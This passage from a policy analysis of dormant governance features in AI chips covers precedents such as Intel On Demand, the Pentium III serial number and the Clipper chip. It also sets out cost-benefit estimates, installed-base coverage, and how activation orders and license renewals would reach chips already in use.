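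Intel revived the idea in 2021 for data center processors, first as Software Defined Silicon and later as Intel On Demand. It covered fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server chips, which contained specialized circuits for jobs such as moving data and balancing network loads. Some models shipped with these circuits switched off. According to Intel, customers could pay once to activate a feature or pay according to use.

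The unlocking procedure is a working example of activation by signed permission. Lenovo, which sold servers with these processors, documented the owner's side of it, and the Linux kernel documentation (2022) covers what happens in the chip:

1. The owner orders a feature and receives an authorization code by email.
2. The owner reads the processor's inventory number, which identifies that one chip.
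3. The owner enters the code, the inventory number and the server's serial number on Lenovo's website, which generates an activation key.
4. Software on the server writes a key certificate into the processor's permanent memory, followed by an activation file for the feature.
5. Circuits in the processor use the certificate to check that the activation file is authentic. If it is, they change the processor's configuration.
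6. The owner shuts the server down completely and restarts it, and the feature starts working.

Intel (2022) also specifies one certificate for the processor's licenses and another for its usage meter, which by default counts in one-second ticks. An attestation service can sign measurements of both, so an outsider can detect a false copy. Intel therefore sold a data center processor that combined attestation, metering and licensing. This is better evidence of feasibility than a design on paper, but attackers had little reason to test it. Breaking the scheme would have gained them a few extra functions, while breaking a license check on AI accelerators could free an entire data center from a treaty limit.

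Intel appears to have ended On Demand. It archived the program's public code repository on November 10, 2025, and removed many related web pages, according to TechSpot. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* noted that newer Xeon processors do not have On Demand. Intel made no announcement, so the press has inferred the program's end from these signs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, buyers mainly complained that Intel seemed to be charging twice for circuits already in the processor.

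The switched-off circuits are still in those Xeons, but if Intel and its partners stop issuing activation keys, any feature an owner has not yet unlocked will stay off permanently. Intel reached this point about four years after unveiling the program, even though it had paying customers. A dormant governance feature would bring in no revenue, yet someone would still have to guard its signing keys, maintain the software that issues orders and keep staff who understood a chip the manufacturer no longer sold.

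### The Pentium III serial number

Intel had learned in 1999 how buyers could react to a function that served other people. On January 20, it announced that every Pentium III would carry a unique serial number that software could read (Brand, 1999, *Intel Chip ID and Privacy*). Intel promoted the number as a security aid for online shopping and banking, but privacy groups expected websites to use it to follow people around the internet.

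The Pentium III had one instruction for reading its serial number and another for blocking further access. *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature* (Gladman, 1999) explains that the block lasted only until the next reset. Each time the PC started, the number was therefore readable until a program blocked access.

Intel soon promised to disable the number by default and let users turn it on. The privacy groups argued that browsers and other software could secretly turn it back on, and they asked the US Federal Trade Commission to order a recall of chips already shipped, according to IT World Canada. According to Gladman, a program would first have had to get the PC to restart, which is not much of an obstacle. Other critics objected to the identifier "whether the default is on or off" in a January 28 letter to Intel's chief executive, which appears in ACLU's *Privacy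 Downside to Intel Inside* (1999).

Users also could not easily tell whether their serial number was enabled. AnandTech's *Intel Pentium III* pointed out that the only way to check was Intel's own utility program, so people had to trust the company. The promised default may not have lasted either. One PC manufacturer stated in its manual, under the heading *Why would I want to turn off my processor serial number?*, that the vast majority of Pentium III systems shipped with the number enabled. The companies that assembled the PCs, not Intel, installed the software that set the default.

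After a boycott and criticism from a member of Congress, Intel reportedly left the serial number out of its next processor design. An anonymous Intel employee told the press that the benefits did not justify the damage to the company's reputation. The backlash also led Intel to drop planned support for hardware digital certificates, a security function that banks wanted.

A better lock would have answered part of the criticism. If the number had been behind a fuse, or if reading it had required a signed permission, no browser could have turned it on. A lock would not have satisfied people who objected to having any identifier in the chip. But the inventory number that On Demand required is also a unique identifier in an Intel processor, and it drew no comparable boycott. Servers are bought by businesses, which want to keep track of them and do not use them to browse the web. Most buyers of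 AI accelerators are in the same position, although a foreign buyer may worry more about the US government than about advertisers.

### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip was a US government design for encrypting telephone calls. The National Security Agency developed it in consultation with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and law enforcement, according to testimony in U.S. Congress' *1993 Congressional Hearings* (1993). The White House (1993) announced it on April 16 of that year, promising stronger encryption than many commercial products offered and a built-in way for authorized agencies to listen to criminals' calls.

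Each chip had its own 80-bit key, and the government kept a copy in two parts. NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department, held one part, and the Treasury Department's Automated Systems Division held the other. The government stressed, in an explanation that Godwin (1994) forwarded to a mailing list, that one part alone was no help in decrypting a call. The usual way to achieve this is to make one part a random 80-bit number and choose the other so that combining them gives the key, which makes either part alone look random. If the key had been cut in half, someone with 40 of the 80 bits would have had only about a trillion possibilities left to try, instead of about 10^24.

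To listen to a call, investigators needed legal authorization, normally a court order under wiretap law. They presented proof of it to both agencies, collected the two parts for that device and combined them. In k-of-n terms, this was a two-of-two rule, so either agency could block access by refusing, and losing either part would have ended access to that device.

The split protected people against a dishonest official or a break-in at one agency. It offered less protection against the government as a whole, because both agencies belonged to the executive branch and the Attorney General chose them. A foreign company would have had little more reason to trust two US departments than one. The same would be true if activating an accelerator's dormant features required approval from two agencies of a single country.

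Unlike a dormant feature, Clipper was active from the start. Agencies could decrypt a device's calls from the day someone first used it, without sending the device an order that its user might block. Unused wiretapping functions in telephone switches are a closer match, because someone has to turn them on, as intruders did in the Greek wiretapping case. Two Clipper key parts opened only one device, whereas a single signed order might activate a dormant feature in a manufacturer's entire installed base, which would make the signing keys far more valuable to a thief.

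In February 1994, the White House announced that the Commerce Department had approved Clipper's design as a voluntary standard for federal agencies. Few private buyers chose it, and the government abandoned it within a few years. The access method depended on people buying the device, and the criminals it was meant to catch could buy other devices.

### Who gained, who could refuse, and what still worked

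| | Who gained from activation | Could the owner refuse? | Did the feature work when wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | Mainly the owner, through better security | Yes, by staying on Windows 10 and losing free security fixes | On most business PCs, though some owners needed new hardware |
| IBM capacity on demand | The owner, who got more capacity, and IBM, which got paid | Yes | Yes, and the owner could test it first |
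| Intel upgrade cards and On Demand | The owner and Intel | Yes | Yes, while Intel supported the programs |
| Pentium III serial number | Companies that wanted to identify PCs | Partly, through software that had to hide the number after each restart | Intel dropped it before it came into wide use |
| Clipper | Police and intelligence agencies | Only by not buying the device | Rarely relevant, because so few people bought it |

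The paid schemes worked because the owner wanted the result. An IBM customer downloads the record and a Xeon owner restarts the server because each gets something in return. Without that motive, the same procedure fails at the first step that depends on the owner. A governance feature could reuse On Demand's technology fairly directly, but not its delivery method.

Microsoft's experience is more useful to a regulator because the company got many owners to act who otherwise would not have. Accelerator manufacturers have similar leverage, and NVIDIA has already used some of it to spread the use of Fleet Intelligence. This pressure works best on companies that need the next chip, driver or support contract. A government with a stockpile of accelerators and finished software can do without all three, much as a Windows 10 PC keeps running without updates. Such a government may also be the main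 target of an activation order.

Buyers of the Pentium III and Clipper could also refuse by objecting or shopping elsewhere before the product had spread. NVIDIA's customers have fewer alternatives, so a feature in every NVIDIA data center GPU would probably reach a large installed base even if buyers disliked it. The feature would also give the customers who objected most a reason to support a rival manufacturer.

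## What it costs to build a feature in early and what it saves

A manufacturer pays for a dormant feature in every chip it makes, but the feature saves money only if someone activates it. O'Gara and colleagues describe the benefit of governance features as "optionality for policy-makers". Whether that option is worth having depends on its cost. Nobody appears to have published the full cost of a dormant governance feature, but research on active features, location checks and chip costs provides some of the figures.

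### What inclusion costs

Design and verification (checking before manufacture that the circuits behave as intended) cost about the same whether the manufacturer sells a thousand chips or a million. The most detailed figures are for FlexHEG, the design that puts a guarantee processor and a protective enclosure around an accelerator. Petrie and Aarne estimate the development work for an outside team:

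| Part of the system | Estimated work |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2 to 10 person-years |
| Guarantee processor | 2 to 4 person-years to study existing processors, then 10 to 40 to design a new one |
| Log of the computations that accelerators perform | About 24 person-years |
| Automatic checks of the log against rules | 4 person-years for basic checks, and 10 or more for advanced ones |

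These add up to between 52 and 92 person-years, or more if the advanced checks prove difficult. Petrie and Aarne expect this work to cost $10 million to $100 million. That would pay for a working system, but not for building it into a leading accelerator or for the stronger enclosure that enforcement requires. A protected meter alone should cost much less to design. Manufacturers could also build on current chips, which already contain many of the necessary parts.

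Extra die area is probably a small cost. Petrie estimated that the thousands of blocks in his off-switch would take up about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips by the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The processor die therefore accounts for at most a third, and 0.5% of that is about 0.17% of the total, or $83 on a chip with $50,000 of components. The true figure should be lower, because $50,000, the average implied by Grunewald's figures in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, is closer to the selling price than to the component cost. The cost rises if the die is already as large as the factory can make it, because the new blocks would then displace useful circuits. Losing 0.5% of the performance of a $50,000 chip would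 cost the buyer about $250.

Key provisioning means giving each chip its own secret key at the factory and recording the matching public key. NVIDIA already puts keys into the H100, so a dormant feature would mainly add the activation authority's key and a registry that outsiders could trust. There is no public figure for the cost of either.

There are also no figures for the cost of testing a function that nobody uses. Each chip would spend longer on the factory's test equipment, and some chips would fail only because of the dormant part. If the manufacturer discarded one chip in 1,000 for this reason, at $50,000 each, the loss would average $50 per chip. Counting a discarded chip at its full price is reasonable while demand exceeds supply, as it still did in November 2026 according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The manufacturer could instead sell the failed chips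 without the feature, but the buyers the feature most needed to cover would then seek out those chips.

As long as the chips stay in use, someone has to guard the signing keys, fix flaws in the dormant firmware and keep the activation procedure working. For example, a security maintenance team of 20 people at $500,000 each per year would cost $100 million over ten years, which is the top of Petrie and Aarne's range for the cost of developing FlexHEG.

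The last cost is lost sales, if buyers distrust the feature and choose another supplier. But the feature could also increase sales. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) recommended that the US Commerce Department define security and governance features and promise that new export restrictions would not apply to chips that had them. A manufacturer might then sell chips that it otherwise could not export. This exemption makes most sense for active features, however, because a dormant one gives the government no information about a chip or control over it until activation.

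### The alternatives after a decision to govern

The savings from building a feature in early depend on what a government would have to do without it. Sometimes a firmware update could add the feature later, so building it in early would save almost nothing. One example is checking a chip's location by timing its reply to a server. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that the chips already have the communication hardware this requires, so NVIDIA would only need to issue a firmware update. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by the think tank IAPS, estimates that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

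Identity keys are the closest thing to a real test of the option argument. Manufacturers put them into accelerators for commercial security reasons, and the keys later made a location check cheap on chips already in use. The case also shows that building in a dormant feature early is worthwhile only for parts that firmware cannot add later, such as protected counters or a gate that can stop the chip. If a chip lacks those parts, a government can replace it, attach external devices to its server or rely on inspections.

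Replacing the chips is the most expensive choice. Five million chips at $50,000 each would cost $250 billion. When Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* appeared, buyers were spending tens of billions of dollars a quarter on AI chips, so an order of that size would have taken more than half a year of world supply. The government would also have to collect or disable the old chips, because otherwise they could stay in use alongside the new ones.

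The net cost of replacement is lower than the purchase price, because the new chips are better. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a buyer gets per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. After three years at that rate, a dollar buys 3.3 times as much performance, and replacing the capacity of a $50,000 chip costs about $15,000. Much of the replacement would happen anyway. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator generation stops being useful for the most advanced AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. A government that can wait that long doesn't have to pay for early replacement, but chips without the feature will remain in use in the meantime.

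Using external devices avoids having to discard working chips. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for an outside team to add a guarantee processor. Amazon already fits its own network cards to one of NVIDIA's largest systems. Other candidates are a spare expansion slot and the removable module that manages a server. Petrie and Aarne think deployment could take two to four years if integration proves straightforward. An attacker could detach such a device more easily than a circuit inside the chip, so the server would also need a protective enclosure.

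Cankaya proposes a different retrofit in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Network taps, which copy the data passing along a cable, would record what each server does. Inspectors would receive only signed hashes, short codes that identify the data without revealing it. They could later choose random samples, and the owner would have to submit the original data to a sealed computing environment, which would repeat the computation to check whether the record was true. Cankaya wants the system to use existing parts and take weeks or months to deploy. It would also need cameras, controlled access and possibly guards at every site.

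Neither proposal includes the cost of installation per chip. The 52 to 92 person-years for FlexHEG are a one-time research effort, however many servers later receive the device. Cankaya gives only a target, saying that political and commercial acceptance will probably require a cost below 10% of that of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. For a $50,000 chip, those limits are $5,000 and $500.

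A government could spend up to $100 million developing an external device to retrofit later, instead of building a feature into the chips early. If the device were cheap, a built-in feature would save little. Rival states might also insist on external devices even if the chips had built-in features. Cankaya considers it an unsolved problem to prove that an advanced chip is free of supply-chain tampering, and a country that agreed would not rely on a meter built by its rival.

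Inspections cost far less than either replacement or retrofits. Grunewald estimates that 70 visits a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if larger sites were visited more often. This would cost about $2.50 per chip a year. For 5 million chips, that means 4,200 visits and $12.5 million a year. The US export control agency makes only about 1,500 checks a year on goods of all kinds, so Grunewald proposes that importers hire accredited private auditors.

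Timed location checks are cheaper still for the same task. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a Georgetown University research center, compared them with physical inspections and found the timed checks more cost-effective and easier to extend to more chips. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that the team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them. He still recommended inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests a similar combination, and notes that timed checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

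Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also puts the total cost of location checks below $1 million, but it attributes the figure to a colleague of Grunewald's, so this is probably the IAPS estimate again. CSET judged the cost "feasible but non-trivial". The Chip Security Act would require location verification, and CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that it would cost the federal government $12 million through 2031, not counting any costs to industry. Even if the total were several times these amounts, location checks would cost only a few dollars per chip.

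These inspection figures cover only where a chip is and who has it. Counting servers doesn't show how much computation they did last month, and an inspector can't make a chip stop. Inspections are therefore a poor substitute for a dormant usage meter or license check, though they are a cheap way to do the job of a dormant location check.

### The choice as an option

The decision can be written as a comparison between a certain cost now and an uncertain saving later. Include the feature if

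F + Nc + L < pqNR

where:

- F is the fixed cost of design, verification and maintenance
- N is the number of chips shipped with the feature
- c is the added cost per chip, including area, keys and testing
- L is the loss from sales that distrust prevents
- p is the probability that someone activates the feature during the chips' useful life
- q is the share of those chips that still work and can be reached at activation
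- R is the retrofit cost avoided per chip

The left side is what the manufacturer spends whether or not the feature is ever activated. The right side is the expected saving, pqNR, where qN is the number of chips that can be activated, R is the saving per chip, and p is the probability that activation happens.

In an invented example, F is $200 million, N is 5 million, c is $50, p is 5%, q is 70%, R is $5,000 and distrust costs no sales. The manufacturer spends $200 million plus 5 million × $50, or $450 million. The expected saving is 0.05 × 0.7 × 5 million × $5,000, or $875 million, so the feature is worth including. The result changes easily, and the table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

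| Change to the invented example | Cost | Expected saving | Include the feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $450 million | $875 million | Yes |
| Lost sales of $500 million | $950 million | $875 million | No |
| Added cost of $250 per chip | $1,450 million | $875 million | No |
| 2% chance of activation | $450 million | $350 million | No |
| 30% of chips working and reachable | $450 million | $375 million | No |
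| Retrofit cost of $500 per chip | $450 million | $87.5 million | No |
| Retrofit impossible, so replacement at $15,000 per chip | $450 million | $2,625 million | Yes |

The estimate is most sensitive to lost sales. At $50,000 a chip, losing 10,000 sales, only 0.2% of the 5 million chips shipped, would reduce revenue by $500 million. A manufacturer that counted lost profit instead of lost revenue could tolerate a somewhat larger fall in sales, but still well under 1% unless its margins were thin.

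A cost per chip that would be acceptable for a feature in daily use can also be far too high for one that may never be activated. Petrie and Aarne guess that a cost increase of 1% to 2% would begin to burden AI developers in typical circumstances, and that the limit might rise to 5% to satisfy a regulation or 20% with high-level support. In the example, where the chance of activation is 5%, the option stops being worthwhile when c exceeds $135, or about 0.3% of the chip's price.

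The chips' short useful life limits p, the chance that the feature is activated while they are in use. If the chips stay useful for about three and a half years, a 5% chance of activation in that period corresponds to about 1.5% a year. A government that expects to need the feature in ten years has no reason to put it into chips sold today, except to gain experience. Keeping the option open also means paying for design and testing again with each new generation of chips.

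The probability of an activation order (p) and the share of chips it could reach (q) should be estimated together. Governments may be most likely to order activation during a conflict with the chips' owners, when the owners would be most determined to prevent it. The estimate of q should therefore reflect how many chips an order could reach during such a conflict, rather than under normal conditions.

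R needs the most care, because it counts only if someone would pay for the retrofit. In the example, 3.5 million chips are working and reachable, and fitting devices to them would cost $17.5 billion. A government might decide not to pay that much, and the benefit of the dormant feature would then be the smaller amount at which the government valued the control it provides. If that amount were $1,000 per chip, the expected benefit would fall to $175 million, well below the cost of building the feature in.

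A cheaper alternative limits R in the same way. If inspections at $2.50 per chip a year would suffice, four years of them cost $10 per chip, and the expected saving from building the feature in early is $1.75 million in the example, less than any plausible dormant feature would cost. For some chips, a retrofit is not available at any price. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, and whoever holds them will not return them to have a monitoring device installed.

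The formula leaves out time, which may be the strongest reason for early inclusion. If an activation order could take effect in weeks and a retrofit took three years, the dormant feature would also provide three years of control that no later spending could buy. The expected value of that control belongs on the right side of the formula. If a government valued it at $10 billion and the chance of activation were 5%, this would add $500 million to the saving, enough to offset the lost sales in the table. That estimate would depend almost entirely on how dangerous the government thought uncontrolled chips would be.

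The formula also combines costs and savings that fall on different parties. The manufacturer bears the design cost and the lost sales, and passes some of the other costs on to buyers. The savings go to a future government, or to owners who would otherwise pay for a retrofit. A manufacturer acting in its own interest would therefore leave the feature out even when the total savings exceeded the total costs. CNAS's proposals for public research funding and easier export rules would both give manufacturers more reason to include it, and a legal requirement would oblige them to.

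### How fast coverage grows

A dormant feature is of little use until enough chips have it. Suppose the cumulative number of chips doubles every year and none retire. If the installed base is one unit when the first equipped chips go on sale, it is 2^t units after t years. The old chips still make up one unit, so the equipped share is

1 − 2^(−t)

If the total doubles each year, the share is 50% after one year, 75% after two and 87.5% after three. For any growth rate, the share after n years is 1 − 1/gⁿ, where g is the number by which the total multiplies each year.

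Computing capacity has grown faster than the number of chips. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports growth of about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that pace, equipped chips would provide 70% of all capacity after one year and 91% after two. They would make up a smaller share of the number of chips, because newer chips are more powerful. If capacity grew by only 30% a year, equipped chips would provide 41% of it after two years.

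These calculations assume that every new chip has the feature. If manufacturers with 60% of new sales included it, coverage after two years of doubling would be 45% instead of 75%, and it could not exceed 60% while the old chips and the other manufacturers' chips remained in use. The calculations also start at the first sale, and new hardware takes years to design. If sales began two years after the decision to add the feature, coverage would take four years from that decision to reach 75%, even with the feature in every new chip.

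Even if most AI chips have the feature, many may still lack it. According to Epoch AI's sales data, cumulative world capacity is more than 15 million H100-equivalents. If that much capacity already existed without the feature when equipped chips went on sale, it would be enough for 150 clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents each, and selling more equipped chips would not remove any of it. Coverage of 75% might let a regulator measure most AI computing, but enforcing a treaty meant to prevent even one secret training run would require waiting for the old chips to wear out or become too slow, or finding them by other means.

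### Dormancy compared with immediate activation

Governments could also activate the feature from the first day, but dormancy seems cheaper because nobody has to operate the system until someone needs it. An active licensing scheme requires staff to decide who qualifies, servers to issue licenses, and a way to handle appeals and mistakes. It can also fail and leave chips idle. If a $50,000 chip lasts four years, it costs about $34 a day, so an outage that idled 100,000 chips for a day would waste about $3.4 million.

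Suppose an active feature cost $10 per chip per year to operate. Operating it on 5 million chips for four years would cost $200 million. If the chance of activation were 5%, keeping the feature dormant would avoid at least $190 million of that on average. Dormancy would not reduce the $450 million for design, manufacture and maintenance in the earlier example. It might increase that amount, because a dormant feature needs a test mode and either a latch or signed permission, which an active feature can do without.

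For simple features, the operating costs that dormancy postpones may be too small to matter. CBO expects federal spending under the Chip Security Act to average roughly $2 million a year. Keeping a location check dormant to save that much would make little sense if designing and protecting the activation mechanism cost the manufacturer more.

Governments can also wait until activation to settle how a feature will be used, including the limit for training runs, the length of a license interval and which owners deserve an exemption. But buyers decide whether to trust the chip when they order it, so they have to consider every rule that an activation authority might later impose. An active feature with published limits could worry them less than a dormant one with open-ended powers, so dormancy may not lower L.

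Activating a feature immediately also has benefits that dormancy gives up. Engineers can find faults while the manufacturer still supports the chip, and regulators can see ordinary readings before they set thresholds. Some features also help the owner. CNAS notes that AI developers already want stronger hardware security to protect their models, and that much of the same research would make governance features more reliable. If owners would use a function anyway, the manufacturer can recover part of its cost by switching it on from the start. The financial case for dormancy is clearer for a license check or a usage limit, which burdens owners every day it is active and gives them little in return.

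## How an activation order reaches chips already in use

The financial case for staying dormant is strongest for license checks and usage limits, but owners also have the most reason to keep these features off, and an activation order has to pass through servers they control. Most of the steps described here, from the decision to activate a feature to its effect on the chip, come from published designs for firmware updates and chip licenses. The rest are inferred.

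### From decision to confirmation

Suppose that a group of governments agrees to cap training runs at 10^26 operations, and that 5 million accelerators in use contain a dormant feature that can enforce the cap. Activation takes six steps:

1. The activation authority writes the order. This is a small file that names the feature, the chips it covers, the cap and a serial number higher than that of any earlier order. An error in the list of chips could leave out a whole production batch. Without the serial number, someone could save the order and use it again after the authority had withdrawn it.
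2. The key holders sign the file. Their signatures cover its exact contents, so changing one digit means signing again. The process stops here if too few of them agree or if they have lost their keys.
3. The manufacturer sends the order to owners, with new firmware if the feature needs it. Petrie proposes a similar division of labor for licenses, in which the regulator approves and signs them and the manufacturer distributes them from its existing servers. An owner might never download the files.
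4. The chip checks the signatures, the device number and the serial number. A genuine order will fail if the authority has changed its keys since the chip left the factory and the owner skipped the update that introduced the new ones.
5. The chip writes a fuse or installs the firmware, and usually has to restart. A power cut at the wrong moment or a bug in the firmware could leave it unable to start. Even a smooth restart interrupts the chip's work, so the operator of a large training run has to save its progress first.
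6. The chip returns a signed report of its firmware version and the state of the feature. The authority compares these reports with the manufacturer's list of chips.

A missing report is hard to interpret because the chip may be broken, in a warehouse or in a smuggler's hands, or its owner may have refused the order. If 2% of the 5 million chips never report, that is 100,000 chips, enough for one of the largest training clusters. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a state could move chips to a secret data center and claim that they had gone missing. That excuse is plausible only if some chips do go missing, so better tracking before activation would make a missing report more suspicious.

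A data center with no internet connection can follow the same steps by hand. In Petrie's licensing scheme, the owner collects the chips' device numbers and sends them to the regulator, by email in the simplest version. Staff could then carry the signed files in on a storage device and carry the chips' reports out. A military site might refuse to let any file leave, in which case the authority could still activate the chips but could not confirm that it had.

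### Why an owner can ignore the order

A fully dormant chip works without contacting anyone, so nothing requires it to check for an activation order. Making it check a server every day would not help, because the owner could block the connection and the chip would have to keep working. If it stopped, it would have depended on the server since the day of sale, and so would not have been fully dormant. Signatures do not solve this problem either, because they prove that an order is genuine but not that it is the latest one.

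The manufacturer could bundle activation with an update that owners want for another reason, such as a fix for a serious security flaw. Some owners would accept it, while others would keep the old firmware despite the flaw. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that if nobody forces updates, owners can skip any that don't benefit them, so the rules on a chip can only become more permissive. That could work for a chip that starts with strict rules, but a dormant feature starts with no rules in effect, and activation adds them.

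An activation order can compel an unwilling owner only if the chip has a timer that runs from the day of sale and restricts the chip when an expected message does not arrive. Because the timer is already active, such a chip does not meet the strict definition of dormancy, even if its usage rules remain dormant.

### Licenses that name a minimum version

For FlexHEG, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator periodically receive a new license that names the oldest firmware version allowed. The guarantee processor would block an accelerator that has run too long without a new license or whose firmware is older than the license allows.

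The scheme could activate a dormant cap as follows. Version 7 of the firmware has no cap, and for years the authority gives every owner who asks a license with 7 as the minimum version. When governments decide to activate the cap, the manufacturer releases version 8, which contains it, and the authority makes 8 the minimum version in every new license. An owner who ignores the update can keep using version 7 until the current license runs out. After that, the accelerator stops working until the owner installs version 8.

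In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the firmware expires instead. Every device would lock down if its firmware expired before the governments involved agreed on the next version, so the design lets some of those governments extend the current one. A government could use this to avoid activation by publicly approving the cap while secretly signing an extension of the old firmware for its own data centers. The chips there could not detect that a newer version existed.

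The chip also needs a way to measure the license interval. A secure clock measures calendar time, so the license runs out on a predictable date. But the clock needs power even when the chip is unplugged, and the owner has a reason to slow it down. A cycle counter measures only use. At one billion cycles per second, a 90-day license covers about 7.8 × 10^15 cycles, which would last 180 days on a chip that ran half the time. Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator could secretly leave chips idle to save up usage time, and suggest requiring usage reports.

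Owners might also stockpile unused licenses. With one 90-day license in use and another in reserve, a chip could avoid the cap for almost 180 days. Petrie proposes that, before issuing more licenses, the regulator require attestation that the owner has used the earlier ones.

Licenses can arrive by any route, including a storage device, so the chips do not need an internet connection. For sites that need frequent renewals, Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a one-way link that would let licenses in but let no data out through it. The diode is enough if the authority can issue licenses from a list of device numbers, but Petrie's off-switch would also need a separate way to send data out, because each security block must first send a new random number. Reports confirming activation would need one too.

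### How long activation takes

With a 90-day license interval, a chip that received its license an hour before the order can run under the old rules for almost 90 days. If owners renew on the last day and renewals are spread evenly over time, the new rules cover a third of the chips after 30 days and two-thirds after 60, with an average wait of 45 days.

An owner can do a lot of computing in that time. If 100,000 chips each sustain 400 trillion operations per second, then in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they perform

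100,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

This is three times the cap, and the chips would pass 10^26 after about 29 days. An owner who knew the order was coming could renew every license the day before and then complete a training run the order was supposed to prevent.

Shorter intervals reduce the delay but require more renewals and make outages more harmful. The table assumes 5 million chips, each renewing on the last day of its interval, with renewal dates spread evenly across the chips. It also assumes a cost of $34 for each day a chip is idle. The outage is a three-day failure of the licensing service.

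| License interval | Longest wait | Licenses issued per year | Chips idle by the end of the outage | Cost of the outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 90 days | 20 million | 3% | $8.5 million |
| 30 days | 30 days | 61 million | 10% | $26 million |
| 7 days | 7 days | 261 million | 43% | $109 million |
| 1 day | 1 day | 1.8 billion | 100% | $425 million |

Owners can protect themselves against outages by renewing early. If they renew halfway through each 90-day license, and the new license replaces the old one, every chip can keep working through an outage of up to 45 days. But every chip would also have at least 45 days left when the order arrived, raising the average wait to about 68 days. Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, which would leave time to restore communications or to send licenses by satellite or on physical storage devices.

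A 90-day wait may be acceptable for a routine rule, but an emergency order would need to work faster. For example, a US rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on November 19, 2026, and data centers already above its limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, according to Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*.

Petrie and colleagues would let the authority shorten or lengthen the renewal interval as circumstances change. But a chip receives a shorter interval only when it next renews, so moving every chip from 90 days to seven could take 90 days. The authority would therefore need to shorten the interval before an emergency for the change to reach every chip in time.

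Outages would also do less harm if a chip without a valid license fell back to a limited mode, in which it could still run small workloads, instead of stopping. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* expects such a mode to be very difficult to build into early versions. Petrie and Aarne add that if the fallback has a security flaw, the manufacturer cannot fix it without the owner's cooperation.

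### When voluntary activation is enough

A timer is unnecessary if governments only want owners to be able to prove what they have done. Petrie and Aarne think voluntary updates are enough for attestation, because the signed report shows which set of guarantees it covers. An owner who never activates the feature keeps a working chip but cannot prove that it complies with the new rules. Whether this matters depends on who demands the proof and what they can withhold if the owner can't provide it.

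For chips already sold, Petrie suggests that governments compel the firmware update by law if they can. Otherwise, the US export control agency could require the update from buyers who want to keep a "presumption of approval", which means the agency will normally approve their future purchases. The manufacturer could also make the update a condition of the warranty. Cloud customers could add pressure by renting only chips that can prove compliance.

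NVIDIA already attaches other conditions to new chips. Neoclouds must list their customers and each customer's capacity needs before NVIDIA allocates them GPUs, Faisal reports, citing The Information. NVIDIA can also take chips back if a neocloud's data center is late. A neocloud that depends on the next delivery would probably activate a dormant feature if NVIDIA made activation a condition of that delivery. NVIDIA is also adding a compliance chief who will report to its chief executive and board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

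US legislation may soon strengthen this pressure for location checks. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill. *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that a cosponsor of the act said NVIDIA representatives had told him, though never in writing, that the company could implement the required chip tracking. Amendment text from June, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), applies the requirement to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. A seller can make activation a condition of such a transaction, but has no similar leverage over an owner who keeps a chip they already have.

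The threat of losing market access, contracts or support is therefore enough to make an owner comply when the owner needs one of them for longer than the restriction would hurt. It is not enough for smugglers, or for a state with a stockpile and its own engineers. It may also fail with a company that needs only three months of unrestricted computing, because a lost warranty or a refused order next year would come too late to stop the training run. A cap meant to restrict these owners needs the timer.

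Even if two rival governments are both willing to activate, the one that goes first takes a risk, because the other can delay and briefly become the only one able to break the new rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the two sides take turns binding some of their chips to the rules for a fixed period. With ten rounds of 10% each, the first side would restrict only a tenth of its chips before seeing whether the other followed. Each side could also promise to renew its commitment well before it expired, so that a failure to renew would warn the other side.

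### Staged rollout and failed updates

A faulty activation update could do more damage than a late one. If it permanently disabled one chip in 1,000, it would destroy 5,000 of the 5 million chips, a loss of $250 million at $50,000 each. A test on 100 chips would miss a fault this rare about 90% of the time, while a test on 3,000 would miss it about 5%. The sample also needs to include every chip model and every common server design, because a fault might affect only one of them.

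After tests on its own chips, the manufacturer could update a few thousand chips belonging to volunteers, then 10% of the installed base, then the rest. The authority could control the order by writing the new minimum firmware version into some chips' licenses before others. But if the volunteer and 10% stages took two weeks each and the license interval was 90 days, the last chips might not come under the new rules until 118 days after the rollout began. Testing the firmware while the feature was still dormant would save time.

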